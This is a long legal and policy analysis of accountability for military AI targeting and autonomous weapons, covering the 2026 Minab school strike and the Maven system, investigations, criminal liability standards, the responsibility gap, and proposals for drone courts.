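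Little evidence has been published. In a December 2024 report, the US military admitted two civilian deaths but did not specify whether they happened in Iraq or in a separate incident in Syria that day, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. Most sources described al-Rawi as a civilian, but one listed him among a militia's "martyrs", so Airwars includes him only in its highest estimate of civilian deaths. The case seems to have ended with an admission and a condolence letter, without a public explanation of how the mistake happened.

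Without records of which strikes used AI, researchers also struggle to tell whether it makes strikes safer. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the software reduced harm. The number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed, so this does not show that AI caused the increase. A log that marked each AI-assisted strike would let researchers compare strikes with and without AI more fairly.

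### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In November, *Ex-top aide urges Hegseth to quit over Iran war as Pentagon unravels*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, gave a total of 156. Iranian officials had earlier claimed 168 to 180 deaths, but those figures had not been independently confirmed, according to a journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

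The mistake began with an outdated record. The school's grounds had belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until 2015, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). By 2017 walls separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site was still listed as a Guard facility when staff entered it into the Maven Smart System, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

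People disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed the analysts who compile target lists. They thought AI might even have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or finding the school through an internet search.

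In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave a different account to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times carried. They confirmed that the intelligence was outdated but added that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent information. Staff had used Maven to cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

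These accounts are compatible. The software may have worked as designed while people wrongly assumed that it performed a certain check, which would be an error of omission. The September account deserves more weight on this point because its sources had direct access to the investigation, though they are anonymous and the Pentagon has not published its evidence. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This could help if staff do not treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is valid.

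Just Security cited reporting in the summer that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If the reporting is correct, someone knew of the problem and went ahead, which is much worse than wrongly expecting the software to detect it. A good log would record whether a warning appeared, who opened it and who decided to continue.

The log should also show when the missiles struck. Early reports put the two strikes about 40 minutes apart, but Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* quotes a munitions researcher who thought the school and the base were hit at the same time or nearly so. If the strikes were 40 minutes apart, an investigator should ask whether anyone could have seen the damage and stopped the second missile.

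### Nine months without a report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school. Within two weeks a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion, and on 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said.

In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The same month, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the United States still had not publicly accepted responsibility.

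In October, Hegseth's advisers told some staff they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The investigation was officially still going on. No report was public by early December.

The case therefore passed quickly through the first two steps and stalled somewhere between findings and publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether the commander has referred anyone for discipline. Delay can be reasonable if witnesses are still at war or investigators need to recover data, but an election is a poor reason to withhold the causes of a mistake that other crews could repeat.

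### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon expanded its work on preventing civilian harm after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Congress created an office for this purpose in 2022. Specialists map civilian buildings around a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. After a strike, they help to assess the harm and apply the lessons.

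Hegseth dismantled most of the military's civilian-harm teams after taking office in 2025. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that he had cut staff across several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab target, partly because few remained and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine.

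A review might have saved the school, because online maps labelled the building as a school and it had its own website. Centcom's one remaining specialist could hardly have checked 1,000 targets, but a team of ten might at least have checked those next to civilian neighbourhoods.

The written policies on civilian harm have survived better than the staff. Just Security notes that the legal framework remains intact on paper, and NDTV reports that the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 contains new material on civilian harm. Centcom also held a symposium on reducing it in October. These measures do not replace people who have time to examine a target before an attack or investigate the attack afterwards.

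### What Congress has proposed

Several bills introduced in the Senate in 2026 would improve records. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. It would also write a civilian-harm office into law, though legal status alone doesn't guarantee that an office has enough staff. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require documentation and audits for high-risk uses of AI, and Senator Adam Schiff's would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.

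Parts of these ideas entered the annual defence bill, which the House and Senate draft separately before negotiating a common text. The Senate version would create a repository of failures involving autonomous weapons and military AI. The House version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and extend the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive to software that materially influences decisions about force. This extension would close an important gap, because the current directive probably does not cover Maven. The updated directive would also have to set requirements for auditability and traceability.

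The proposals are weaker on investigations. According to Just Security, they give little guidance on which information the military must keep, and most focus on technical failures. The Minab strike might never be entered in a repository of such failures if Maven displayed the outdated record correctly. None of the Senate bills deals with investigations after AI has contributed to civilian harm.

The House defence bill would also require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. This deadline has a loophole, because the 30 days do not start while the Pentagon maintains that its investigation is continuing. The Senate draft also seeks to force the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations. In October the negotiators were still working on the final text.

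### Who should investigate

The main argument for outside investigators is that internal ones can have conflicts of interest. The general investigating the Minab strike came from outside Centcom, but Centcom's commander, whose forces carried out the strike, ordered the inquiry. A finding that commanders demanded too many targets too quickly, or that cuts to civilian-harm staff contributed to the error, would embarrass people far senior to the analysts who overlooked the school.

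The Kuwait inquiry suggests that this problem also arises when the victims are the military's own personnel. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) says the army's report concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent casualties, although some soldiers had described shortcomings in sworn statements. More than 50 of the report's nearly 400 pages are blank. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the attack, called for an outside investigation because the military "investigating itself just isn't really working". The army may have had good reasons for preferring other evidence to the soldiers' statements, but readers of the redacted report cannot easily judge those reasons.

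The military also has serious reasons for secrecy. A targeting log may reveal what a satellite can see, who supplied intelligence and which disguises make the software less accurate. If an enemy learned that a particular net reduced the software's confidence in a rocket launcher from 0.8 to 0.3, it would use more of those nets. Military investigators already have security clearances and understand how a targeting staff works. An outsider might mistake a normal shortcut for negligence, or fail to notice that an officer skipped an essential check.

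These arguments are stronger reasons to limit publication than to leave the whole investigation to the armed forces. Outsiders can obtain clearances, and officers can explain technical matters to them without controlling the findings. Without helping an enemy, the Pentagon could also reveal much about Minab, such as the age of the satellite images and whether anyone received a warning. Courts face a similar problem with secret evidence, but an investigator can examine a file without having to disclose it to an opposing party.

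Outside investigators have a harder task when they lack access to military records and witnesses. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission, whose report is not binding, concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Public images and the school's website strongly support the conclusion about verification. The conclusion about negligence depends more on what particular people knew, which the Pentagon's logs and witnesses could help to establish.

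Congress could become a more powerful outside investigator. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have signalled that they will investigate the conduct of the war, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*. Committees can demand documents and question witnesses in secret. They are independent of the military but not neutral, because their members have political reasons to blame or protect the defence secretary.

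A permanent body outside the chain of command would probably be better. It would need investigators with security clearance, military advisers and a right to obtain logs without the consent of the command under investigation. It should have to publish its main findings within a fixed time after the strike, with extensions only for stated reasons. With a six-month deadline, the findings on Minab would have been due on 28 August 2026.

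## Criminal and disciplinary responsibility

If an investigation finds an officer at fault for a wrongful strike, she can face discipline from her armed force, criminal charges, or both. Discipline ranges from retraining to removal from command, and superiors can usually impose it with less proof than a criminal court would need. A conviction can send an officer to prison, so prosecutors must prove every element of a defined crime, including her state of mind. State of mind is especially hard to prove with autonomous weapons, because when they kill the wrong people it is usually by mistake, and war-crimes law deals mainly with people who meant to do harm.

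### Ordering an attack and failing to prevent one

An officer is directly responsible for a war crime if she commits it, orders it or deliberately helps someone else commit it. Command responsibility separately makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by her subordinates. An officer who orders drones to attack a hospital is directly responsible, and her general may bear command responsibility if he heard about the order and did nothing.

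The first Additional Protocol and the *Rome Statute*, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), define most of the relevant crimes. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an unlawful attack is a war crime under the Protocol only if it kills or injures civilians. The statute has no such condition, so an officer who deliberately fires at a school bus could be guilty under it even if she misses. This could help prosecutors who struggle to prove that an attack by opaque software caused particular deaths.

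Under Article 28 of the statute, the ICC can convict a military commander for other people's crimes if all of the following are true:

- Forces under her effective control committed a crime that the court can try.
- She knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so.
- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.
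- The crime resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

Effective control means a real ability to influence what the forces do. A colonel whose militia ignores her orders may lack it, while a man with no official rank may have it if fighters obey him.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, since it covers a commander who failed to find out. It applies only to military commanders and people who effectively act as military commanders. Other superiors, such as civilian officials, are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A civilian official who never opened the reports she received would therefore be harder to convict than a general who did the same.

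National courts would hear most cases, and the laws they apply vary. When the ICC had 123 member states, the Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance for war-crimes lawyers, counted at least 16 that had adopted all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders. At least 50 others had various provisions for punishing commanders. The United States has not joined the ICC and tries its service members mainly in courts-martial.

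### Why a machine cannot be the subordinate

The doctrine of command responsibility does not make a commander liable for an autonomous weapon's actions as if the weapon were a soldier. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a weapon cannot commit one because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. The ICC can try only human beings. The commander also could not fulfil her duty to punish the subordinate or hand it over to prosecutors if the subordinate were a weapon.

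Some scholars nevertheless think the relationship is similar enough for command responsibility to apply. Bo and colleagues point out that this view conflicts with principles that states agreed in Geneva, under which accountability cannot pass to machines. Mako's article for the Lieber Institute first states that command responsibility "fails when applied to AWS" (autonomous weapon systems), but later recommends the doctrine as a key way to punish commanders who deploy weapons with serious, foreseeable defects.

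Command responsibility applies when a human subordinate uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime and the commander fails to act. If the commander deploys a weapon she knows is defective, prosecutors should charge her as the person who launched the attack. They then cannot rely on the "should have known" standard and must prove a more culpable state of mind.

### Which states of mind count

Lawyers distinguish several states of mind by what a person wanted and what she foresaw.

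| State of mind | Meaning | War crime under Protocol I? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | She wants to hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect intent | She wants something else but is practically certain that she will hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | She foresees a risk to civilians and takes it without justification | Probably | Probably not |
| Negligence | She fails to notice a risk that a careful officer would have noticed | No, for the attacker | No, for the attacker |

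The Protocol requires an attacker to act "wilfully". The ICRC and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted this word to include recklessness, though some lawyers disagree. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires a person to mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Awareness that a result may occur does not easily fit these words.

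Many European legal systems also recognise *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harmful result and accepts it. ICC judges thought in 2007 that Article 30 covered this state of mind, but other judges rejected that reading in 2009. Bo and colleagues consider the question still open for unlawful attacks, partly because the statute uses a separate term, "intentionally", to define these crimes.

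Failing to take precautions, such as checking a target against a recent photograph, violates humanitarian law but is not in itself a war crime under either treaty. Prosecutors can use the failure as evidence that the attacker intended to hit civilians.

### Two warnings about a drone-defence gun

Suppose an air base in a country at war has an automated gun that shoots down drones. Small air ambulances still use a civilian airfield nearby. The manufacturer and another base have each sent a warning that the gun sometimes misidentifies small propeller aircraft as drones. An officer switches on automatic fire, and the gun shoots down an air ambulance, killing three people. Her liability depends largely on the content of the warnings and how she responded to them.

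| What the officer knew and did | State of mind | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| No warning reached her, and the gun had passed tests with small aircraft | None that is blameworthy | No crime |
| Both warnings sat unread in her inbox | Negligence | No war crime, but discipline or a lesser charge under national law |
| She read both, blocked fire towards the flight path and told the operator to watch for aircraft | Justified risk-taking | Probably no crime |
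| She read both, knew about the ambulances and changed nothing, though no attack seemed likely | Recklessness | Possibly a war crime under Protocol I, probably not under the Rome Statute |
| The warnings said the gun fired at almost every small aircraft, and she knew one was approaching | Indirect intent | Probably a war crime under both treaties |

In the fourth case, the officer's lawyer would argue that she directed the gun at drones, which are lawful targets, and never directed an attack at civilians. Prosecutors might reply that the attack was indiscriminate. But neither treaty defines a specific crime of indiscriminate attack that covers failing to distinguish civilians from military targets, so a conviction would depend on how judges interpreted the broader crimes.

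How long she left the gun on also matters. Suppose one warning said that the gun misidentified one small aircraft in 50, and ten fly past each day. If the errors are independent, the chance that it fires on at least one of them is about 18% in a day and over 99% in a month. An officer who switches the gun on for a day takes a serious risk, but one who leaves it on for a month can be almost certain that it will fire on a civilian aircraft, which is much closer to Article 30's "will occur". It is unclear what period a court would consider, so the base's log should show each time she renewed the setting.

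Two warnings may also be weaker evidence than they seem. The second base may have forwarded the manufacturer's message, or both warnings may concern an old version of the software. If an engineer told the officer that an update had fixed the fault, she could reasonably believe him. Bo and colleagues note that users of a weapon may assume that the people who developed and tested it acted in good faith. An officer who knowingly breaks a restriction from the legal review has a much weaker excuse. If the manual prohibited automatic fire while air ambulances were flying and she ignored this rule, prosecutors could use that to prove what she knew.

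Lawyers disagree about whether an operator who could have stopped the gun but fails to halt an unlawful attack commits the same war crime as someone who launches it. This uncertainty matters only if the operator had time to act. The Protocol requires states to repress serious violations that result from a failure to act when there is a duty to do so, but the negotiators of the Rome Statute rejected a general rule on omissions.

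The base commander might be liable under Article 28 if she knew that the officer was about to commit a war crime and failed to stop it. If the officer and everyone else in the organisation were merely negligent, nobody committed a war crime, so there was none for the commander to prevent, even if she should have noticed the officer's carelessness.

Ordinary criminal law could fill some of this gap, because many countries punish negligent killing. American military law, for example, includes an offence of negligent homicide. But members of regular armed forces have immunity from ordinary prosecution for acts of war that comply with humanitarian law. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder for helping to bring down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The judges found that the men had no such immunity and that mistakenly believing the aircraft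 was military would not have excused them. The officer at the air base belongs to a regular force, so prosecutors would first have to show that her attack violated humanitarian law.

### Minab and knowledge divided among many people

The distinction between recklessness and negligence was central to the UN mission's findings on the school in Minab. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission concluded the United States hit the school "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission classified this as the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

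The mission attributed this awareness to a state, but a criminal court needs a particular person who had it, and that person may be hard to find. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times said the strike resulted from an accumulation of small decisions. The analyst who had noticed changes at the site did not choose the target, and the staff who chose it may never have seen the analyst's note. Prosecutors cannot establish one person's guilt by combining that person's decision with someone else's knowledge. If commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, as some reports claim, the case against them would be much stronger.

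The Pentagon's delay in reviewing the intelligence could also affect any prosecution. A source cited in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) said that the review could have served as evidence, though it would not have determined fault by itself. An American official replied that the special investigation was meant to replace the review. The investigation's findings reached Centcom in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to a need to examine failures that went back years.

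### The responsibility gap

The philosophical argument for a responsibility gap is older than these cases. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general, Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. The maker of an ordinary machine can do this or tell the operator how. But if a machine keeps changing its own rules as it learns, neither can predict what it will do. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

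In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He assumed that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers are not to blame if they warned that it might make such choices. Blaming the commander is unfair because she did not control the choice. The aircraft cannot be responsible either, since nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

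Critics often reply that the officer is responsible for the decision to deploy. Someone who lets a dog loose in a playground after two warnings that it bites cannot excuse herself by saying that she didn't know which child it would bite, and neither can the officer who read two warnings about her gun excuse herself in this way. Sparrow anticipated this reply. He accepted that officers can be responsible for the risks of ordinary weapons that go astray, but thought it unfair to extend this to a machine that really chooses its own targets. His objection has some force against his imaginary aircraft, but the gun that mistakes an air ambulance for a drone is more like a shell with a faulty fuse, because it has not chosen to kill civilians in any similar sense.

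The reply is weaker if the weapon does something that thorough testing gave no reason to expect. Matthias's argument is strongest for software that keeps learning during use. Bo and colleagues report that some states have declared they would never deploy weapons that use it. If engineers stop the learning before deployment, they can test the version that the officer will use, though not in every situation it will meet.

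Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. Kuwali's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* recommends a "chain of responsibility" that assigns duties to designers, programmers, commanders and the state. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, argues nearly the opposite, that spreading responsibility leaves nobody liable because no single person understands or controls the system well enough. But a person can be guilty of her own part in a disaster without understanding the whole system. An engineer who hides a failed test knows what he has done, even if he does not know how the air base works. GIGA's argument is more convincing when each fault is small, because minor mistakes by ten people can together destroy an aircraft even though none of the ten deserves prison.

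The law can reduce this problem by imposing duties of care. It could require engineers to test the gun with small aircraft, the manufacturer to send warnings within a day, and the officer to read them before switching on automatic fire. An investigator could then check who failed to do a specific job, which is much easier than working out who could have predicted the software's behaviour.

Civilians would still sometimes die even when everyone had done their job. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could do so. People who believe that every wrongful death in war must have a culprit will not accept this. But armies already use missiles that may have undetectable defects, and few people think that someone must go to prison whenever such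 a defect makes one miss.

Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, proposes to close the remaining gap with "imputed accountability", making people or institutions answer for acts they may not have committed themselves. This is reasonable if it means a state compensates the victims or a minister resigns, but it would be unjust to imprison an officer who had done everything right. Reed also admits that a credible international mechanism would be hard to achieve.

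### Engineers and procurement officials

An engineer who deliberately programs a gun to attack air ambulances can be guilty of a war crime, like anyone else who intends to kill civilians. More commonly, an engineer has made an early design choice that turns out badly. The most suitable charge would then be aiding and abetting, but it faces several obstacles.

Under the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer who cut corners to meet a deadline did not have that purpose. Other sources of international law may require only that he knew his work would assist a crime, but he may not have known who would use the gun or where. Prosecutors must also connect his conduct to an armed conflict, which is difficult if he wrote the software in peacetime and easier if he updated it during the war. His contribution must have had a substantial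 effect on a crime that somebody actually committed, and the officer did not commit a war crime if he made an honest mistake.

In the air ambulance case, the fault might go back to a contractor who supplied too few pictures of propeller aircraft four years earlier. An engineer trained the software on them, a procurement official accepted tests that included no such aircraft, and other engineers retrained the software a dozen times. To link the pictures to the deaths, prosecutors would have to show that more pictures would probably have prevented this error. Engineers could retrain the old software with more pictures and run it on the gun's recorded data. If the new version recognised the ambulance in 95 of 100 attempts, that would be useful evidence. But the defence could point out that the officer knew about the fault and switched the gun on anyway, which makes her decision a more direct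 cause.

The procurement official's responsibility depends on what she knew. If she accepted weak tests because experts told her they were adequate, she is probably not guilty of anything. If she knew the gun had failed a test and signed the approval anyway, she may have breached her duties as an official, whether or not anyone can prove she assisted a war crime.

National laws against fraud avoid much of the difficulty because they punish the lie itself. In 2022 an American court sentenced a metallurgist to two and a half years in prison for falsifying tests of steel for navy submarines. Prosecutors did not have to show that any hull had failed. An engineer who faked the gun's test results could face a similar charge before the gun was used. Fraud law would not apply to an engineer who honestly reported poor results that nobody read.

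### Discipline after Kunduz and Kabul

Armed forces often respond to mistaken attacks with discipline or no punishment. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. The crew were searching for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. Their targeting system pointed to an empty field, so they looked for a building that matched the description they had received and chose the hospital. They had taken off in a hurry without loading the list of protected sites.

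Centcom's investigation found that some of those involved had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. In April 2016 the military announced administrative or disciplinary measures against 16 people, including a general. These included reprimands, counselling and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. Centcom's commander, General Joseph Votel, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. This reasoning is incomplete if recklessness is enough for a war crime, as the ICRC believes. MSF wanted an independent investigation, but there never was one.

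The American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten people, seven of them children, and no one was punished. American forces had followed a white car for hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bomb attack. He worked for an American aid group. The air force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law. In December 2021 the defence secretary accepted his commanders' advice not to discipline anyone.

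The attackers in both cases thought they were hitting a legitimate target. The Kunduz investigators identified rules that particular people had broken, whereas Said described a combination of mistakes in Kabul. Discipline can therefore have a responsibility gap too. A commander could reduce it by assigning each check to a named person. In Kabul, someone would then have had the job of looking for evidence that the driver was harmless.

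Discipline suits many cases in which an officer was careless but not criminal. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* notes that a commander can violate humanitarian law without committing a war crime that the ICC could try. States must suppress these lesser violations too, and Bo and colleagues list disciplinary proceedings among the ways to do so. Losing her command might be a proportionate penalty for the officer who left two warnings unread, but a reprimand would be far too lenient for one who read them and knowingly endangered the air ambulances for no good reason. An officer's own superiors also usually decide how to proceed, and they may prefer a quiet reprimand to a trial at which she could describe the orders they gave her.

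### A negligence standard or a new offence

Bo and colleagues recommend that states clarify what knowledge and care they expect from everyone who develops or uses autonomous weapons. Kuwali would also adapt criminal law to cover people who authorise, program or deploy them. Legislators could do this by making negligence enough for a war crime or by creating a specific offence.

The best argument for a negligence standard is that officers can benefit from ignorance under the current rules. An officer who reads two warnings and uses the gun anyway may be reckless, while one who never opens them is only negligent. Some countries already punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies a similar standard to commanders.

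However, almost any fatal mistake can look negligent in hindsight. Prosecutors might choose the officer nearest to the weapon and make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Officers might also become too cautious. If an officer faces prison for shooting down an aircraft by mistake but only a reprimand when an enemy drone gets through, she has a strong reason to leave the weapon off. People may also be less willing to report near misses if their reports can help convict a colleague. Armed forces could remove much of the reward for ignorance by requiring officers to sign for each warning before they can activate the weapon, because an officer who had signed could hardly claim that she didn't know about it.

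A narrower offence of reckless deployment seems more promising. It would apply to someone who activates an autonomous weapon, or leaves it active, while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that it will attack civilians. Like dangerous driving, it would be a crime even if nobody died, though a death could increase the sentence. Prosecutors would not need to explain exactly why the software made its mistake, because the crime would be taking the risk. Legislatures could adopt the offence for their own countries' forces without waiting for a treaty.

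Courts would still have to decide which risks are unjustified. An officer facing 20 armed drones may reasonably accept a risk that would be unacceptable without an immediate threat, and the law should protect her if she stayed within the limits set by the weapons review. The offence would also not have covered the Kabul strike if, as Said concluded, the people who ordered it honestly believed they were stopping a bomber.

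## Court approval before force is used

Criminal courts hear a case only after someone has died. The law could require a judge's permission before an attack, much as police in many countries need a warrant to search a house. The United States appears never to have required this in an armed conflict, according to *These Aren't the Courts We're Looking For*, a 2013 Opinio Juris article by an opponent of the idea.

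The most developed plan for such a requirement is the "drone court" that American lawyers and politicians began to debate in 2013. The debate was about whether a president's staff could put a named person on a list of people to kill without anyone outside the executive branch checking the evidence. Crews flew the drones by remote control, so these were not autonomous weapons, but an army that lets software propose the names faces the same problem.

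### What the judge would decide

In 2011 an American drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a Muslim cleric and US citizen whom officials accused of terrorism. According to *The Drone Court and Due Process* (McManus, 2016), he was the first American targeted by a drone, and no court had heard his case. In early 2013 the press obtained a Justice Department paper on killing citizens who were senior leaders of al-Qaeda. Several senators and Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, then expressed interest in having a court review such decisions.

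The model for the proposed court was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to approve spying on suspected foreign agents. Its 11 federal judges take turns on duty alongside their ordinary work. The government applies in secret, and usually nobody speaks for the person it wants to watch. A court staff lawyer points out problems in the draft application before a judge rules on the final version. In an emergency, the attorney general can order surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days.

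In *Drone Policy*, Guiora (2013) proposed that this court also decide whether to approve planned strikes. Guiora is a law professor who supports targeted killing and had taken part in decisions about it as a lawyer in the Israeli army. The government would submit the intelligence behind a strike, and a judge would cross-examine the official who presented it. The judge would approve the strike only if the intelligence was "reliable, material and probative", a test Guiora took from the rules on evidence in criminal trials.

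By late 2014, Guiora and another law professor, Jeffrey Brand, had rejected the surveillance court as a model and designed a separate court. As McManus describes the procedure, officials identify a target, order preparations for a strike, and ask for a hearing. Several judges hear the case, by secure video link if necessary. A lawyer with security clearance represents the target, who does not know about the hearing. The lawyer can cross-examine the intelligence analysts and commanders, and can appeal. The court publishes its rulings with the secret passages removed.

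The judges would have to find that the person fits a narrow definition of a target and that the state has a compelling interest in killing him. The government would also have to prove an imminent and significant threat to citizens of the United States or its allies, and show that it could not capture him instead.

| | Surveillance court | Guiora's 2013 proposal | Guiora and Brand's court |
|---|---|---|---|
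| What the government submits | Grounds for watching a suspected foreign agent | Intelligence behind a planned strike | Corroborated intelligence, and reasons for killing the target now |
| Who argues for the target | Usually nobody | Nobody, but the judge questions the official | A lawyer with security clearance |
| Emergencies | Surveillance first, application within seven days | No set procedure, though the state keeps its right to self-defence | Sworn statement first, full review after the strike |

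The drone court described in Military Times' *Professor wants drone court to approve U.S. strikes* (2014) would cover only planned drone attacks on terrorism suspects. A missile fired from a crewed F-16 would not need its approval, and neither would a raid like the one that killed Osama bin Laden. This limit is hard to justify, because the strength of the evidence against a suspect doesn't depend on which aircraft carries the missile. Officials who expected a refusal could also avoid the court by using a crewed aircraft or a raid instead.

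### The case for asking a judge

People can support the court without believing that targeted killing is wrong. Somin (2013), in *Drone Wars*, told a Senate subcommittee that a terrorist leader is as legitimate a target in war as an enemy admiral. But a terrorist leader is harder to identify, because an admiral wears a uniform and holds a rank, while officials have to infer a terrorist's position from informants, intercepted calls and other intelligence. They may make honest mistakes, or an administration may label a political enemy a terrorist. Somin pointed out that the Justice Department's paper did not consider how officials should decide whether someone was a terrorist leader.

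He also cited an estimate by McClatchy Newspapers that drone strikes in Pakistan killed 482 people in the year to September 2011. Only eight were senior al-Qaeda leaders, and 265 were low-level militants. Low-level fighters can be lawful targets, but they are less well known than their leaders, so officials are more likely to confuse them with someone else.

Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, preferred a security court inside the executive branch, where officials would check one another's work. He thought it hard to imagine anything "less suitable for a federal judge" than fast-changing targeting decisions, as quoted in Fox News' *Utah professor calls for drone court*. Somin replied that the president could overrule any internal body, and that junior officials might hesitate to block a strike their superiors wanted. A judge with life tenure has less reason to fear those superiors.

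A court could improve decisions even if it seldom refused permission. Guiora expected officials to find some mistakes while preparing a file for a judge. For example, an analyst who will be cross-examined about why she trusts an informant has a good reason to check first whether he has lied in the past.

Supporters also argue that there is enough time for a court to review a strike beforehand. Steven Barela, who edited the book containing Guiora and Brand's proposal, cites leaked documents in his 2015 Just Security article, *The Imperative of a "Drone Court"*. According to the documents, published by the American news site The Intercept, officials took 79 days on average to approve a target and then had 60 days to carry out the strike. A hearing lasting a day or two would add little to that. But some cases may have been more urgent than the average suggests, and the figures cover one programme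 of planned killings, not a war between armies.

### Facts that change overnight

Jeh Johnson had been the Pentagon's general counsel until shortly before the debate began, and had first-hand knowledge of decisions to use force. In *A "Drone Court"*, Johnson (2013) accepted that independent judges would add credibility and rigour and set an example for other countries that acquire armed drones, but he still described himself as a sceptic.

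One of Johnson's reasons was that some facts change too quickly. He had seen the feasibility of capturing a target change "several times in one night". Officials should keep reassessing whether they can capture a suspect and how imminent the threat is until the last minute. If they had to return to a judge after each change, they might miss their chance to act or become reluctant to look for new information. Johnson thought a court could plausibly decide only whether the person really was a senior al-Qaeda leader plotting to kill Americans.

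In *Drone Courts*, a December 2014 critique for Just Security, the law professor Steve Vladeck reached a similar conclusion. He thought judges could properly decide in advance whether a person met the definition of a target, but could not properly make the other findings Guiora and Brand wanted from them. Brand, Guiora and Barela replied in their own *Drone Courts* that judges assess imminence and alternatives all the time. They added that if nobody can establish these facts before a strike, the public has little reason to trust officials who claim to have done so.

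This is a good reply to anyone who defends a strike based on months-old assumptions. It is less convincing about the final hours, because an officer watching live video can change her mind at once, while a judge would have to reconvene the hearing. Chesney (2013) suggests a better division of labour in *A FISC for Drone Strikes?*. He thinks the serious proposals would have judges review the decision to put a person on the target list, not the decision to fire. The court could then settle who the person is and what he has done, and the commander would still have to decide whether he was alone before firing.

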